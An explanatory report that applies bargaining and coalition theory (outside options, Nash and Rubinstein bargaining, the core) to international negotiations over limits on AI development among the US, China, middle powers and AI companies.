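# Outside options and coalition formation in multi-party negotiations over AI development

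## Who is negotiating limits on AI, and what does each party have if talks fail?

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are discussing whether to slow its development, subject it to outside checks, or pause it. Supporters of restraint fear that more powerful systems could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control. Opponents expect the same systems to bring wealth and military strength, and worry that a country that holds back will lose both to a rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how such talks turn out. It starts from the idea that each party compares the offer with what it would have without a deal, and signs only if the offer is better.

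The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement to restrain development. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. Before their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that forecast and also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the summit Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That understanding concerns the use of AI more than its development. No written statement from the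 talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI).

### What a limit could consist of

A limit is an agreed restraint on AI development, such as a pause, a cap on training compute, or required testing before release. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. Capping it appeals to treaty designers because training requires many specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

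*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime of this kind. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. To make the ban verifiable, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across scattered sites. Each state would verify that the others were complying. Companies could keep running their existing models.

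The research restrictions matter because developers keep finding ways to use less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs nine times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in two years at the slow rate and in less than seven months at the fast rate. A cap on compute alone therefore slows development without stopping it, as Finke (2026) also points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke imagines a cap that the signatories raise in steps as they become convinced that the risks have fallen; a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement.

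*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a coalition of states would restrict research contributing to the most advanced AI, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It would begin with transparency measures and build up to the full restrictions. Governments have so far taken lighter measures. Most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues observed in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House.

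### The vocabulary of bargaining

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the basic ideas with a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want to trade, but they disagree about the price. These prices form the *bargaining range*, the set of deals that every party prefers to its alternative. If the United States would accept up to six months of testing before each model release, and China insisted on at least two, the bargaining range would be two to six months.

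Aruna may also have a firm offer from someone else. That offer is her *outside option*, the best alternative she has if she leaves the talks for good. For the United States, the outside option might be to abandon negotiations with China and build more powerful models as fast as it can.

What a party gets by leaving talks can differ from what it gets while they continue. Aruna, for example, still has the use of the house while she and Mohan haggle. Muthoo calls this benefit her inside option. This report uses the term *disagreement payoff* for what a party gets while talks continue without a deal. An AI developer's disagreement payoff includes the revenue it earns and the progress it makes while governments argue over whether to restrain it.

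When more than two parties negotiate, some of them can form a *coalition*, a group that agrees to act together whether or not the others join. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition of states that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, although its purpose is to secure AI development, not to restrain it. In November 2026 the United States and nine of its partners signed a further declaration on protecting that supply, and China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

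China's complaint concerns an *externality*, an effect of one group's agreement on parties outside it. Externalities can also help outsiders. If the United States and China capped their training compute, a state outside the cap would face less danger from American and Chinese systems and could narrow both countries' lead without giving anything up.

The last term is the *credible threat*, a threat that a party would still want to carry out if the other side ignored it. A chip exporter's threat to stop selling to any state that breaks a compute cap is credible only if the exporter would rather lose the sales than leave the breach unpunished. Barnett thinks any international limit would probably require credible enforcement. He worries that leaders might be unwilling to use force against a violator, but he expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI industry would be frightened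 enough to use it.

### The parties and their alternatives

The United States leads in AI development, with models that Finke estimates are around seven months ahead of China's. Its main alternative to an agreement is to keep racing, and it has the means to do so. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a country hosting so much of the industry has no incentive to constrain it by treaty when it can regulate at home. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

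The United States has the best alternative to an agreement, but that alternative depends partly on its allies and partly on China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American companies rely on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), materials and high-speed memory. China has leverage through rare earths, a group of metals that the electronics industry needs. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Washington pressed Beijing to increase rare-earth exports before the Shenzhen summit.

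China is behind in AI, but not by much. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes continuing to race attractive to Beijing too. It also makes delay bearable, since Chinese research continues until there is a deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

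Chips are the weak point in China's alternative to a deal. The United States bars Chinese firms from the most advanced ones, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processor. Other chips are smuggled in, and Trump ordered a new crackdown on smuggling in November. Washington can tighten either channel. It is hard to judge how much this would hurt, because outsiders disagree about the size of China's AI effort. Brookings quotes private AI investment in 2025 of about $286 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, but warns that the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $98 billion for all Chinese AI investment in the same year. Negotiators who rely on such different estimates will also differ widely on what China would lose by walking away.

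Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or supply-chain control to matter. Most buy AI from abroad and can switch to another supplier. Chinese developers offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models cost very little and are nearly as good as the best. Governments can also build "sovereign AI", which means systems developed and deployed in line with national interests. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) examines this option. Middle powers can also pool their efforts. Britain, for example, has said it will work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security.

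None of these routes leads to full independence. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

A few middle powers have more to bargain with because they help to control chipmaking. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips and that a handful of suppliers provide the key machines and memory. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, as saying that one country may have the design skills, another the manufacturing equipment and a third the harbour from which the finished chips leave. These middle powers could obstruct a rival by refusing to sell, or help to enforce a limit by selling only to those who comply with it. Their choice is limited,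 because US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology.

The leading developers are private companies, and they control much of what governments would be bargaining about. If talks fail, they can keep training and selling models, and Barnett expects them to lobby against limits as they have lobbied against regulation. But a home government can quickly take that option away. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the controls ended.

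| Party | Main alternative to an agreement | What the alternative depends on | Who could take it away | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Race on; obstruct China's access to chips | A lead of about seven months; machines and memory from allies; rare earths from China | Allied suppliers; China, by withholding rare earths or catching up | Finke; Brookings; Business Today |
| China | Race on; buy time while closing the gap | Its own research; knowledge from the leader; chips bought under licence or smuggled | The United States, by ending licences and stopping smuggling | Gan; VOA; Business Today |
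| Middle powers that supply chipmaking | Ally with one side; withhold supplies from the other | Machines, materials and memory that are hard to replace | The United States, through export rules and tariffs | Brookings; Mint |
| Other middle powers | Buy from another supplier; pool resources | American chips and cloud services; Chinese open-weight models | The United States, through licence conditions or demands for exclusivity | Brookings |
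| Leading developers | Race on; lobby against limits | Chips, investors, and permission to sell | Their home governments | Barnett; Brookings |

### Why "weaker" is relative

The quality of a party's AI is a poor guide to its strength in negotiations. By that measure the United States would rank first, China second and everyone else far behind. But an American limit without China would leave Americans exposed to whatever China built, and Barnett argues that states will accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. If the United States wants a limit, it therefore needs China's consent, and China can ask for something in return. If the United States would rather race, that consent matters little to it, and China's position weakens even though its technology has not changed.

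South Korea shows the same gap between capability and leverage. It produced eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but it is a leading supplier of the memory chips that advanced AI processors use. It is less certain that South Korea could use this position to win concessions, because a threat to cut off supply is not credible if the supplier would suffer more than its customer. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supplies to apply pressure, and expects that even a cautious joint effort could lead Washington to threaten licence conditions or tariffs.

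A state with little AI of its own can still affect an agreement by staying outside it. Finke considers a cap signed by China and the members of NATO, and a non-signatory that acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap. Because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice, so that they could resume development before the newcomer caught up. One outsider could therefore unravel an agreement among much stronger states, which gives them a reason to press or pay it to join.

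A party can also gain when rivals compete for it. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration and also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter stating that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The draft suggests that some American officials think it worth keeping a country like Kazakhstan out of rival groups. It also suggests how such a country could lose its leverage, which lasts only while both sides remain open to it.

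### When alternatives move a deal and when they block it

Muthoo's example of a house sale shows how such alternatives can narrow the range of acceptable prices or prevent a deal. He supposes that the market might pick up, so that Aruna could gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan could gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. Aruna will now refuse any price below £53,000 and Mohan any price above £63,000. They can still make a deal, but within a narrower range. If Aruna could instead gain £15,000 elsewhere, she would need at least £65,000. Mohan would still pay no more than £63,000, so no price would suit both.

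Negotiations over AI raise the same two questions of when a change in what the parties could do alone, or with other allies, alters the terms of a limit and when it prevents one. The second question is puzzling. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight, so the existence of a conflict does not explain why talks fail. This argument fits an AI race imperfectly. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, whereas a race may create wealth for those who take part, and a party that expects to profit from racing may prefer it to any settlement the other side would accept.

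## When does a better alternative win a weaker party better terms?

Suppose a leader and a laggard are negotiating an agreement to test AI models before release, and the agreement would be worth 100 points to the two together. The points measure everything either side cares about, and the parties can shift points between them by changing terms such as how long the tests last, who pays for them, and which chips the leader agrees to sell. Carrying on without a deal is worth 20 points to the leader, which profits from its lead, and nothing to the laggard. For now, assume these no-deal values are the same while talks continue as they would be if talks ended.

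Both sides prefer a deal to no deal as long as the leader gets more than 20 and the laggard more than 0. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one division from this wide range. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is its share minus what it would get without a deal (its disagreement payoff). Here the solution is 60 for the leader and 40 for the laggard, where each gains 40 and the product is 1,600. A 70/30 division gives 50 times 30, or 1,500, and an even division gives 30 times 50, also 1,500. When points pass freely between the parties, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are covered, so economists also call the rule "split the difference".

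Nash derived the product from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. The units in which a party measures its payoff should not affect the outcome. The parties should not settle for one division when another would leave both better off. Parties in identical positions should get the same. Removing a division that nobody would have chosen should not change the choice. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) adapts these conditions to larger groups.

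Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Suppose the laggard fears failure so much that it values a certain 25 points as highly as an even chance of 100 or nothing. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its points, which fits that preference, Nash's solution gives it only about 27 points and the leader 73.

### Offers and counteroffers

Nash left out the haggling. Ariel Rubinstein modelled it in 1982 as a game in which one party makes an offer and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round. The rounds can go on forever, but delay reduces the value of an agreement. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point that arrives a round later. If δ is 0.9, each round of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value.

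Let x be the proposer's share of the gain from a deal. A party that refuses today's offer will be the proposer in the next round and will get x then, which is worth δx now. Today's proposer therefore offers δx, the least the other party will accept, and keeps 1 − δx. Since the proposer's share is x, x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1+δ).

In the example the gain is 80, because the leader has 20 without a deal. With δ at 0.9, the proposer takes 42.1 of the 80 points and the other party takes 37.9. The leader ends up with 62.1 if it makes the first offer and 57.9 if the laggard does. With δ at 0.99, the difference almost disappears (60.2 against 59.8). *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that, in general, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the loss from waiting another round becomes negligible.

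Rubinstein proved that his game has only one outcome if the parties believe only credible threats. *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984) gives a proof that is easy to extend to other games. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side would want to depart) and m the least. If the other party refuses an offer, it can get at most M in the next round, so it will accept anything above δM today, and the proposer gets at least 1 − δM. The other party can also get at least m by refusing, so it will not accept less than δm, and the proposer gets at most 1 − δm. Both limits hold only if m and M are equal, at 1/(1+δ).

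Patience strengthens a party in this game even if it has no alternative. If the leader discounts the future at twice the laggard's rate and the rounds are short, the leader gets a third of the 80 points instead of half, which leaves it with about 47 points and the laggard with 53. The effect is more extreme when each party loses a fixed amount per round of delay, a case included in the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). If 100 points are at stake and the first proposer loses 3 per round while the other party loses 2, the proposer gets just 2 points.

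### Why a modest alternative changes nothing

Now a third party offers the laggard a partnership worth 30 points, on condition that it leaves the talks for good. This offer is an outside option, and its value should not replace the laggard's disagreement payoff of 0 in Nash's formula. If it did, the two sides' alternatives would add up to 50, each side would get its own alternative plus half of the remaining 50, and the laggard would get 55.

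Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for doing this. The laggard was going to get 40 anyway. If it threatens to take the partnership unless the leader raises its offer, the leader can ignore the threat, because the laggard would be giving up 40 to get 30. The deal therefore stays at 60/40. Under the *outside option principle*, an outside option affects the terms only if it is worth more than its holder would get without it.

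If the laggard's outside option is worth 50, it would rather leave than accept 40, so the leader has to offer 50. The leader need not offer more, since 50 is enough to keep the laggard from leaving. The laggard could refuse and hold out for more in the next round, but because of the delay, the most it could get then is worth slightly less than 50 now.

If the laggard's outside option is worth 85, the leader would have to hand over at least 85 and could keep at most 15. The leader has 20 without a deal, so the talks end. They fail because the two outside options add up to 105 and the agreement is worth only 100, not because either side made a mistake or misjudged the other.

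| Laggard's outside option | Deal under the outside option principle (leader/laggard) | Deal if the parties split the difference (leader/laggard) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 30 | 60/40 | 45/55 |
| 50 | 50/50 | 35/65 |
| 70 | 30/70 | 25/75 |
| 85 | No deal | No deal |

An outside option worth less than 40 does not improve the laggard's terms. From 40 to 80, each extra point raises the laggard's share by one point and lowers the leader's by the same amount. Above 80, no deal can match the outside option. A middle power that could replace American AI models with Chinese ones therefore gains little by telling Washington so if the American terms are already better than what it would get by switching. It can get better terms once the Chinese alternative is good enough that it would actually switch.

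### When splitting the difference is right

The older rule is correct if the talks may collapse without anyone choosing to end them, for example after a change of government or a spying scandal. *Outside Options* (Muthoo 2009) distinguishes a random breakdown, which forces the parties out, from a party's strategic decision to take an outside option.

Suppose that every refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse, leaving the laggard with its 30-point partnership and the leader with 20. Delay does no other harm. A deal now offers 50 points more than the two fallbacks combined. By the same reasoning as in Rubinstein's game, the proposer takes 26.3 of these points and the other party 23.7. As the risk per round shrinks, the division approaches 45 for the leader and 55 for the laggard, the same as splitting the difference. The partnership now helps the laggard even though it is worth less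 than 40. The laggard doesn't need a credible threat to leave, because any refusal could end the talks and the partnership reduces what it would lose if they ended.

Real negotiators worry about both delay and collapse. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for this case, which multiplies the breakdown payoff by the risk of breakdown divided by the sum of that risk and the discount rate. If the parties discount the future at 10% a year and the talks have a 10% chance per year of collapsing, the laggard's breakdown payoff of 30 points counts as 15. The laggard then gets 47.5, halfway between 40 and 55.

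Splitting the difference is also right when a party benefits from its alternative during the talks. If the laggard could have the partnership while still negotiating, the 30 points would be a disagreement payoff and the laggard would get 55. The survey makes the same point about strikes, where the relevant payoffs are what the workers and the employer receive while the strike lasts.

So the terms attached to an alternative can matter as much as its value. In the example, the same 30-point partnership raises its holder's share by 15 points if it is compatible with the talks and by nothing if it is not. China's own AI research continues during talks, so it improves China's bargaining position even if it is worth less than the agreement on offer. An ally that demands exclusivity does not provide the same advantage. If Washington enforced the rule in its draft letter on Pax Silica, Kazakhstan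 could stay in the Chinese-led grouping only by leaving the American-led one.

Parties may also try to make each other's disagreement payoffs worse. Nash analysed this in 1953 with a game in which both sides first commit themselves to what they will do if there is no agreement, and then bargain. The division depends on the gap between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat can benefit the party that makes it even if it also lowers that party's own disagreement payoff. Suppose the leader stops selling chips until there is a deal, which lowers its disagreement payoff by 5 points to 15 and the laggard's by 15 points to −15. The deal then moves from 60/40 to 65/35. As Binmore and colleagues stress, Nash's result requires binding threats. An embargo already in force meets that condition better than a promise to impose one.

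### How much depends on the rules of the talks

A modest outside option does help a party that cannot make a counteroffer. Game Theory 101, an online course, teaches that better outside options lead to better bargains, mostly using the ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the leader could make such an offer, a laggard with no alternative would get next to nothing, and one with an outside option of 30 would get 30. That is still less than the 40 it would get in Rubinstein's game because of its right to make counteroffers.

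Few negotiators can credibly make a final offer. The credibility of a threat to leave also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. In 1987, Shaked changed this rule to let a party leave just after its opponent refused its offer, as might happen in a market where traders make quick deals by telephone. He found several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them.

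A choice between rival partners creates similar uncertainty. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* examines a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. Suppose one values the good at 100 and the other at 30. According to the outside option principle, patient players will trade at 50, since the weaker buyer's 30 is less than the seller would get anyway. If the weaker buyer's valuation were 70, the price would be 70. But if players can base their behaviour on the whole history of the talks, any price between 50 and 100 can be an equilibrium when the weaker buyer's valuation is 30.

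*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* also predicts a wide range of outcomes when a worker uses a better offer to reopen talks with an employer. If both are patient enough, the wage can lie anywhere between the outside offer and the whole net surplus, and the worker may leave. Adding a third negotiator to Rubinstein's game makes any division a possible equilibrium, even without outside options, if the discount factor δ is at least one half.

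An alternative can even harm the party that holds it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the good. Normally, a buyer with a low valuation would reveal it by answering slowly. If the seller can abandon the talks and sell on the open market, slow answers become a less useful signal and buyers with high valuations no longer always accept at once, so the seller ends up worse off.

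These results weaken the claim that a modest alternative never affects the terms, but they weaken the reasoning behind it less. A party with a fixed outside option of 50 will still refuse 40, and a threat to give up 40 for 30 is still irrational unless carrying it out brings some further benefit. Whether the exact 60/40 split holds depends on the bargaining procedure, and diplomatic talks have no fixed order of offers.

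### Paying for alternatives that nobody uses

When both parties know each other's alternatives and the deal remains worthwhile, Rubinstein's game ends in immediate agreement, so neither party takes its outside option. Having one can still improve a party's terms. The laggard gets 40 without an outside option and 50 with one worth 50, so it would give up to 10 points to create an alternative that it expected never to use. An outside option worth 35 wouldn't improve on the 40 it already gets, so it should give up nothing to create one unless it also feared that the talks might collapse.

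This makes outside options a risky investment for a poor country. A national AI programme that would give it 35 points outside the agreement doesn't improve its terms at all, because outside options only start to help at 40 points. A programme that brings in 20 points during the talks raises the laggard's share by 10, or half a point for each point it brings in. Governments also have reasons to build their own AI that are unrelated to their position in negotiations.

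The spending also shrinks what the parties have to share. If the laggard spends 8 points on an outside option worth 50, it ends up with 42 and the leader with 50, so 8 of the original 100 points are lost. Both would be better off if the leader gave the laggard 45 points not to build the alternative. That bargain depends on the laggard keeping its word and the leader not cutting its offer once the laggard can no longer build the alternative.

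Weakening the laggard's outside option makes sense for the leader only above the same threshold. Reducing it from 50 to 40 saves the leader 10 points. Reducing it from 40 to 0 saves nothing by itself, but it may help if the measure also lowers what the laggard earns during the talks.

### When the alternative rises or falls

The timing of an agreement matters when the laggard's alternative is about to disappear. A laggard with a third-party offer worth 70 can get 70 from the leader today. If the offer expires next month and nothing replaces it, the deal returns to 60/40. The laggard should therefore press for a quick agreement, and the leader has a reason to stall if it can keep the laggard from walking out before the offer expires.

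*Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* (McClellan, 2024) studies how a negotiator who can commit to a strategy should respond when the other side's outside option changes unpredictably and both sides can see the changes. An earlier version, *Outside Options and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (McClellan, 2021), lists peace talks as a possible application, since the cost of resuming a war and the chance of winning it can change while diplomats negotiate.

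Waiting can benefit both sides in this model. Suppose the laggard's outside option is worth 80 today and is equally likely to be worth 90 or 70 next month. An immediate deal would have to give the laggard 80, leaving the leader with 20, which is no more than it gets without a deal. The leader could instead promise the laggard 76 next month. If the outside option rises to 90, the laggard takes it and the leader gets 20. If it falls to 70, the laggard accepts the 76 and the leader gets 24. On average, the laggard gets 83 and the leader gets 22. Ignoring any loss from the delay, both gain because the promised deal insures the laggard against a fall and lets it benefit from a rise.

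Over a longer negotiation, the leader's best strategy is to lower its demands and give the laggard more time to look for alternatives whenever the laggard's outside option reaches a new high, because that is when the laggard is most likely to leave. The leader does not raise its demands again when the outside option declines, so a past peak continues to improve the laggard's terms. The two sides settle if the outside option falls far enough, and the laggard leaves, sometimes after long talks, if it rises past a certain point. McClellan also constructed an equilibrium in which the leader cannot bind itself to this strategy, and it comes close to the same result when offers are frequent.

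The leader loses when the laggard's outside option improves now, but gains when that option is expected to improve later. The prospect of improvement gives the laggard a reason to stay and see what happens, so the leader can demand more without driving it away. McClellan thinks this may explain why an employer negotiating with a worker sometimes writes a glowing reference or allows time for interviews elsewhere.

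A rival's progress during talks may be bad for an AI leader. McClellan's negotiator has a fixed payoff if the talks fail, however well the other side does on its own. But in an AI race, a stronger laggard could threaten the leader's security and take its customers. If the rise in the laggard's outside option from 80 to 90 also reduced the leader's payoff by 10 points, waiting would bring the leader either 10 or 24. The average is 17, less than the 20 it would get by settling at once.

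## What happens when some of the parties can strike a deal without the rest?

So far the third party has been only an outside offer with a fixed value. A real third party would bargain for itself, and the leader could seek a deal with it too. Suppose the leader, the laggard and a third party that makes chipmaking equipment are negotiating a limit on AI development. If all three sign, the agreement is worth 120 points to them together. Any two of them could instead sign a narrower agreement worth 90 points to the pair. A party left on its own gets nothing.

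An equal division gives each party 40 points. The leader and the laggard could do better by leaving together and taking 45 each. The third party would then have nothing, so it could offer the leader 50 points to switch and keep 40 for itself. The laggard, now alone, could then offer the third party 45 to switch again. Under any division the three agree on, some pair could do better by leaving.

### Why there may be no safe division

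A *coalitional threat* is what a subgroup could secure for its members by making its own deal without the rest. The *core* is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. A division in the core must give each pair of parties, such as the leader and the laggard, at least 90 points between them. The requirements for the three pairs add up to 270 points, but this counts each party twice, so meeting them all would take 135 points. The parties have only 120, so the core is empty.

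If each pair could secure only 70 points on its own, the three pairs' requirements would add up to 210. Each party belongs to two pairs, so 105 points would be enough to meet them all. Dividing the full agreement's 120 points equally would give each pair 80, more than it could get by leaving. Once each pair can secure more than 80, or two-thirds of the full agreement, the core is empty, meaning that under any division at least one pair would do better by leaving.

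In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found the general condition for a core to contain at least one division. For three parties that get nothing alone, it requires that no pair be worth more than the full agreement and that the three pairs' values add up to no more than twice the value of the full agreement. One strong pair therefore doesn't empty the core by itself. If the leader and the laggard could secure 90 together and the other pairs nothing, a division that gave those two 45 each and the third party 30 would be in the core. The core is empty in the first example because every party has two attractive partners.

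### When a coalitional threat changes the terms

Vohra and Ray extended Nash's solution to negotiations that groups as well as individuals can leave. They first rule out every division that some group would abandon. Among the rest, they follow Nash and choose the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. An individual's disagreement payoff therefore always affects the terms, while a group's threat to leave affects them only if it rules out the division that the parties would otherwise have chosen.

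Suppose pairs are worth 70 and the three parties share the 120 points equally. If the leader's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 12, each party gets its disagreement payoff plus a third of the remaining 108 points, so the division becomes 48/36/36. If the pairs' value rises from 70 to 80 instead, each party still gets 40. This result extends the outside option principle from single parties to groups.

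This result depends on a condition that Vohra and Ray added to Nash's own. Suppose that the parties have only two divisions to choose from, that no group would abandon either, and that the first is an acceptable choice. It must then be possible to scale up each party's payoff, by the same factor in both divisions, so that the first remains acceptable while the threats stay unchanged. Without this condition, a rule that subtracts part of what each party could get in smaller groups would also meet the remaining conditions. Vohra and Ray leave readers to judge whether the condition is reasonable. They also describe a rival approach by Roberto Burguet and Ramon Caminal, who subtract what each party could expect from joining other coalitions. Under that approach, even a modest alternative partnership can improve a party's terms.

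### Threats that a pair would carry out

If each pair can earn 90 points, no division is in the core. Vohra and Ray avoid this problem by counting a threat to leave only if the deal behind it is itself credible. Suppose that the leader and the laggard have 45 points each and the third party has 30. The third party could propose leaving with the leader and splitting their 90 points, with 55 for the leader and 35 for itself. Both would gain, so the core excludes the 45/45/30 division. But after leaving, the two would have equal bargaining power and no outside options, so they would split the 90 points equally. The leader would get the 45 it already has, so it has no reason to leave.

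By the same reasoning, the laggard stays in the agreement. At least two of the three parties must get 45 each, since any two who would each get less would leave together. That leaves at most 30 for the third party, and of the divisions that meet this condition, 45/45/30 has the highest product. If a pair is instead worth 70, its credible deal is 35/35. Nobody would leave an equal three-way division for that, so each party gets 40.

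| Value of each pair | Points needed to keep every pair in | Is the core empty? | Outcome with credible threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 105 | No | 40/40/40 |
| 80 | 120 | No | 40/40/40 |
| 90 | 135 | Yes | 45/45/30 |
| 110 | 165 | Yes | 55/55/10 |

These outcomes agree with a theorem in the same paper. Vohra and Ray proved that the whole group can always reach an efficient deal, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, under four conditions:

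- The parties can transfer payoffs freely.
- The full agreement is worth at least as much as any two separate groups could obtain between them.
- Each party has the same bargaining weight in every coalition.
- One group's agreement has no effect on anyone outside it.

The example meets all four. If the parties split up, a pair could get at most 90 and the party left out would get nothing, while the full agreement is worth 120.

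The theorem depends on Vohra and Ray's assumption that every coalition divides its gains by the same rule, which excludes the possibility that the leader and the third party sign their 55/35 pact before they walk out. Two governments that could fix the terms of a side treaty in advance would not be bound by that rule, and the 45/45/30 division would no longer be safe. The theory also does not determine which party gets only 30, so each has a reason to find a partner early.

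It also matters whether the parties can freely compensate one another. Vohra and Ray give an example in which three parties can choose only among fixed packages. The packages for all three are worth 3/2/1, 1/3/2 and 2/1/3 to the first, second and third party. Under each package, the two parties that get the least could both do better by leaving together. The second and third, for example, get 2 and 1 from the first package but could get 3 and 2 on their own. No three-way agreement survives, even though none of the two-party pacts would harm an outsider. Money and chip sales can compensate a government for some losses, but a government that fears for its security may not accept them in exchange.

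### When a rival's pact hurts the leader

An externality can make an otherwise impossible deal possible. In the earlier two-party example, talks over 100 points failed because the leader's 20 points without a deal and the laggard's outside option of 85 added up to 105.

Now suppose the laggard's outside option is a pact with a third party that would also hurt the leader, for instance by cutting off supplies or giving the laggard military backing. If the laggard signs it, the leader's payoff falls from 20 to 10. The alternatives now add up to 95, so a deal is possible again. The leader can give the laggard the 85 it still needs to stay and keep 15, which is better than the 10 the leader would get if the laggard left.

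The leader would rather stall, because it has 20 points while the talks continue and ends up with less afterward. But the laggard can end the talks whenever it likes, so the leader has to choose between 15 and 10. Fear of a rival's alliance can therefore make a leader accept a limit that it would otherwise refuse. The laggard demands 85 points whether or not the alliance would harm the leader, but the prospect of harm makes the leader willing to agree.

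The pact improves the laggard's share only if the laggard would rather take it than the deal on offer. A pact worth only 30 to the laggard would leave the 60/40 deal unchanged, however much it would hurt the leader. The exception is when the talks may collapse by accident. With that risk, the same 30-point pact led to a 45/55 division. If a collapse would also cut the leader's payoff to 10, the division becomes 40/60.

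A pact that benefits the leader has the opposite effect. Suppose the laggard's outside option is worth 75, which would normally lead to a deal at 25/75. If the pact also restrained its members' AI development, it might make the leader safer and raise its payoff without a deal from 20 to 30. The two sides' alternatives would then add up to 105, more than the 100 a deal would divide, so the leader would rather let the other two restrain themselves than join them.

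### A breakaway's gain depends on what the others do next

With three or more parties, externalities make a coalitional threat harder to value. The core in the first example came from a *characteristic function*, which assigns each coalition a fixed payoff regardless of how outsiders organise themselves (Montero, 2023). A *partition function* makes that payoff depend on how the outsiders group together, so a party thinking of leaving has to predict how the others will regroup.

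Game theorists traditionally assumed that if a group broke away, the remaining parties would do whatever hurt it most. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, thought this absurd. If one of three firms left a cartel, the other two could flood the market and drive the price down to zero. A firm that expected this would accept any share of the cartel's profits, however small. But it would have no reason to expect this, because the other two would also be ruining themselves. Other theorists assumed that the remaining parties would react in the way that suited the breakaway group best, or that the coalition it left would dissolve, or that it would stay together. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, criticised such assumptions as ad hoc and derived the reaction from what the remaining parties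 would want.

Ray and Vohra show why this matters with two examples. In the first, three identical firms can form a cartel. In the second, three parties can share the cost of something that benefits them all, such as cleaner air. Both examples are rescaled in the table so that a full agreement is worth 120 points.

| Payoff | Cartel | Shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each party, if all three agree | 40 | 40 |
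| The party that leaves, if the other two stay together | 53 | 80 |
| Each of the other two, if they stay together | 27 | 10 |
| Each party, if all three act alone | 30 | 0 |

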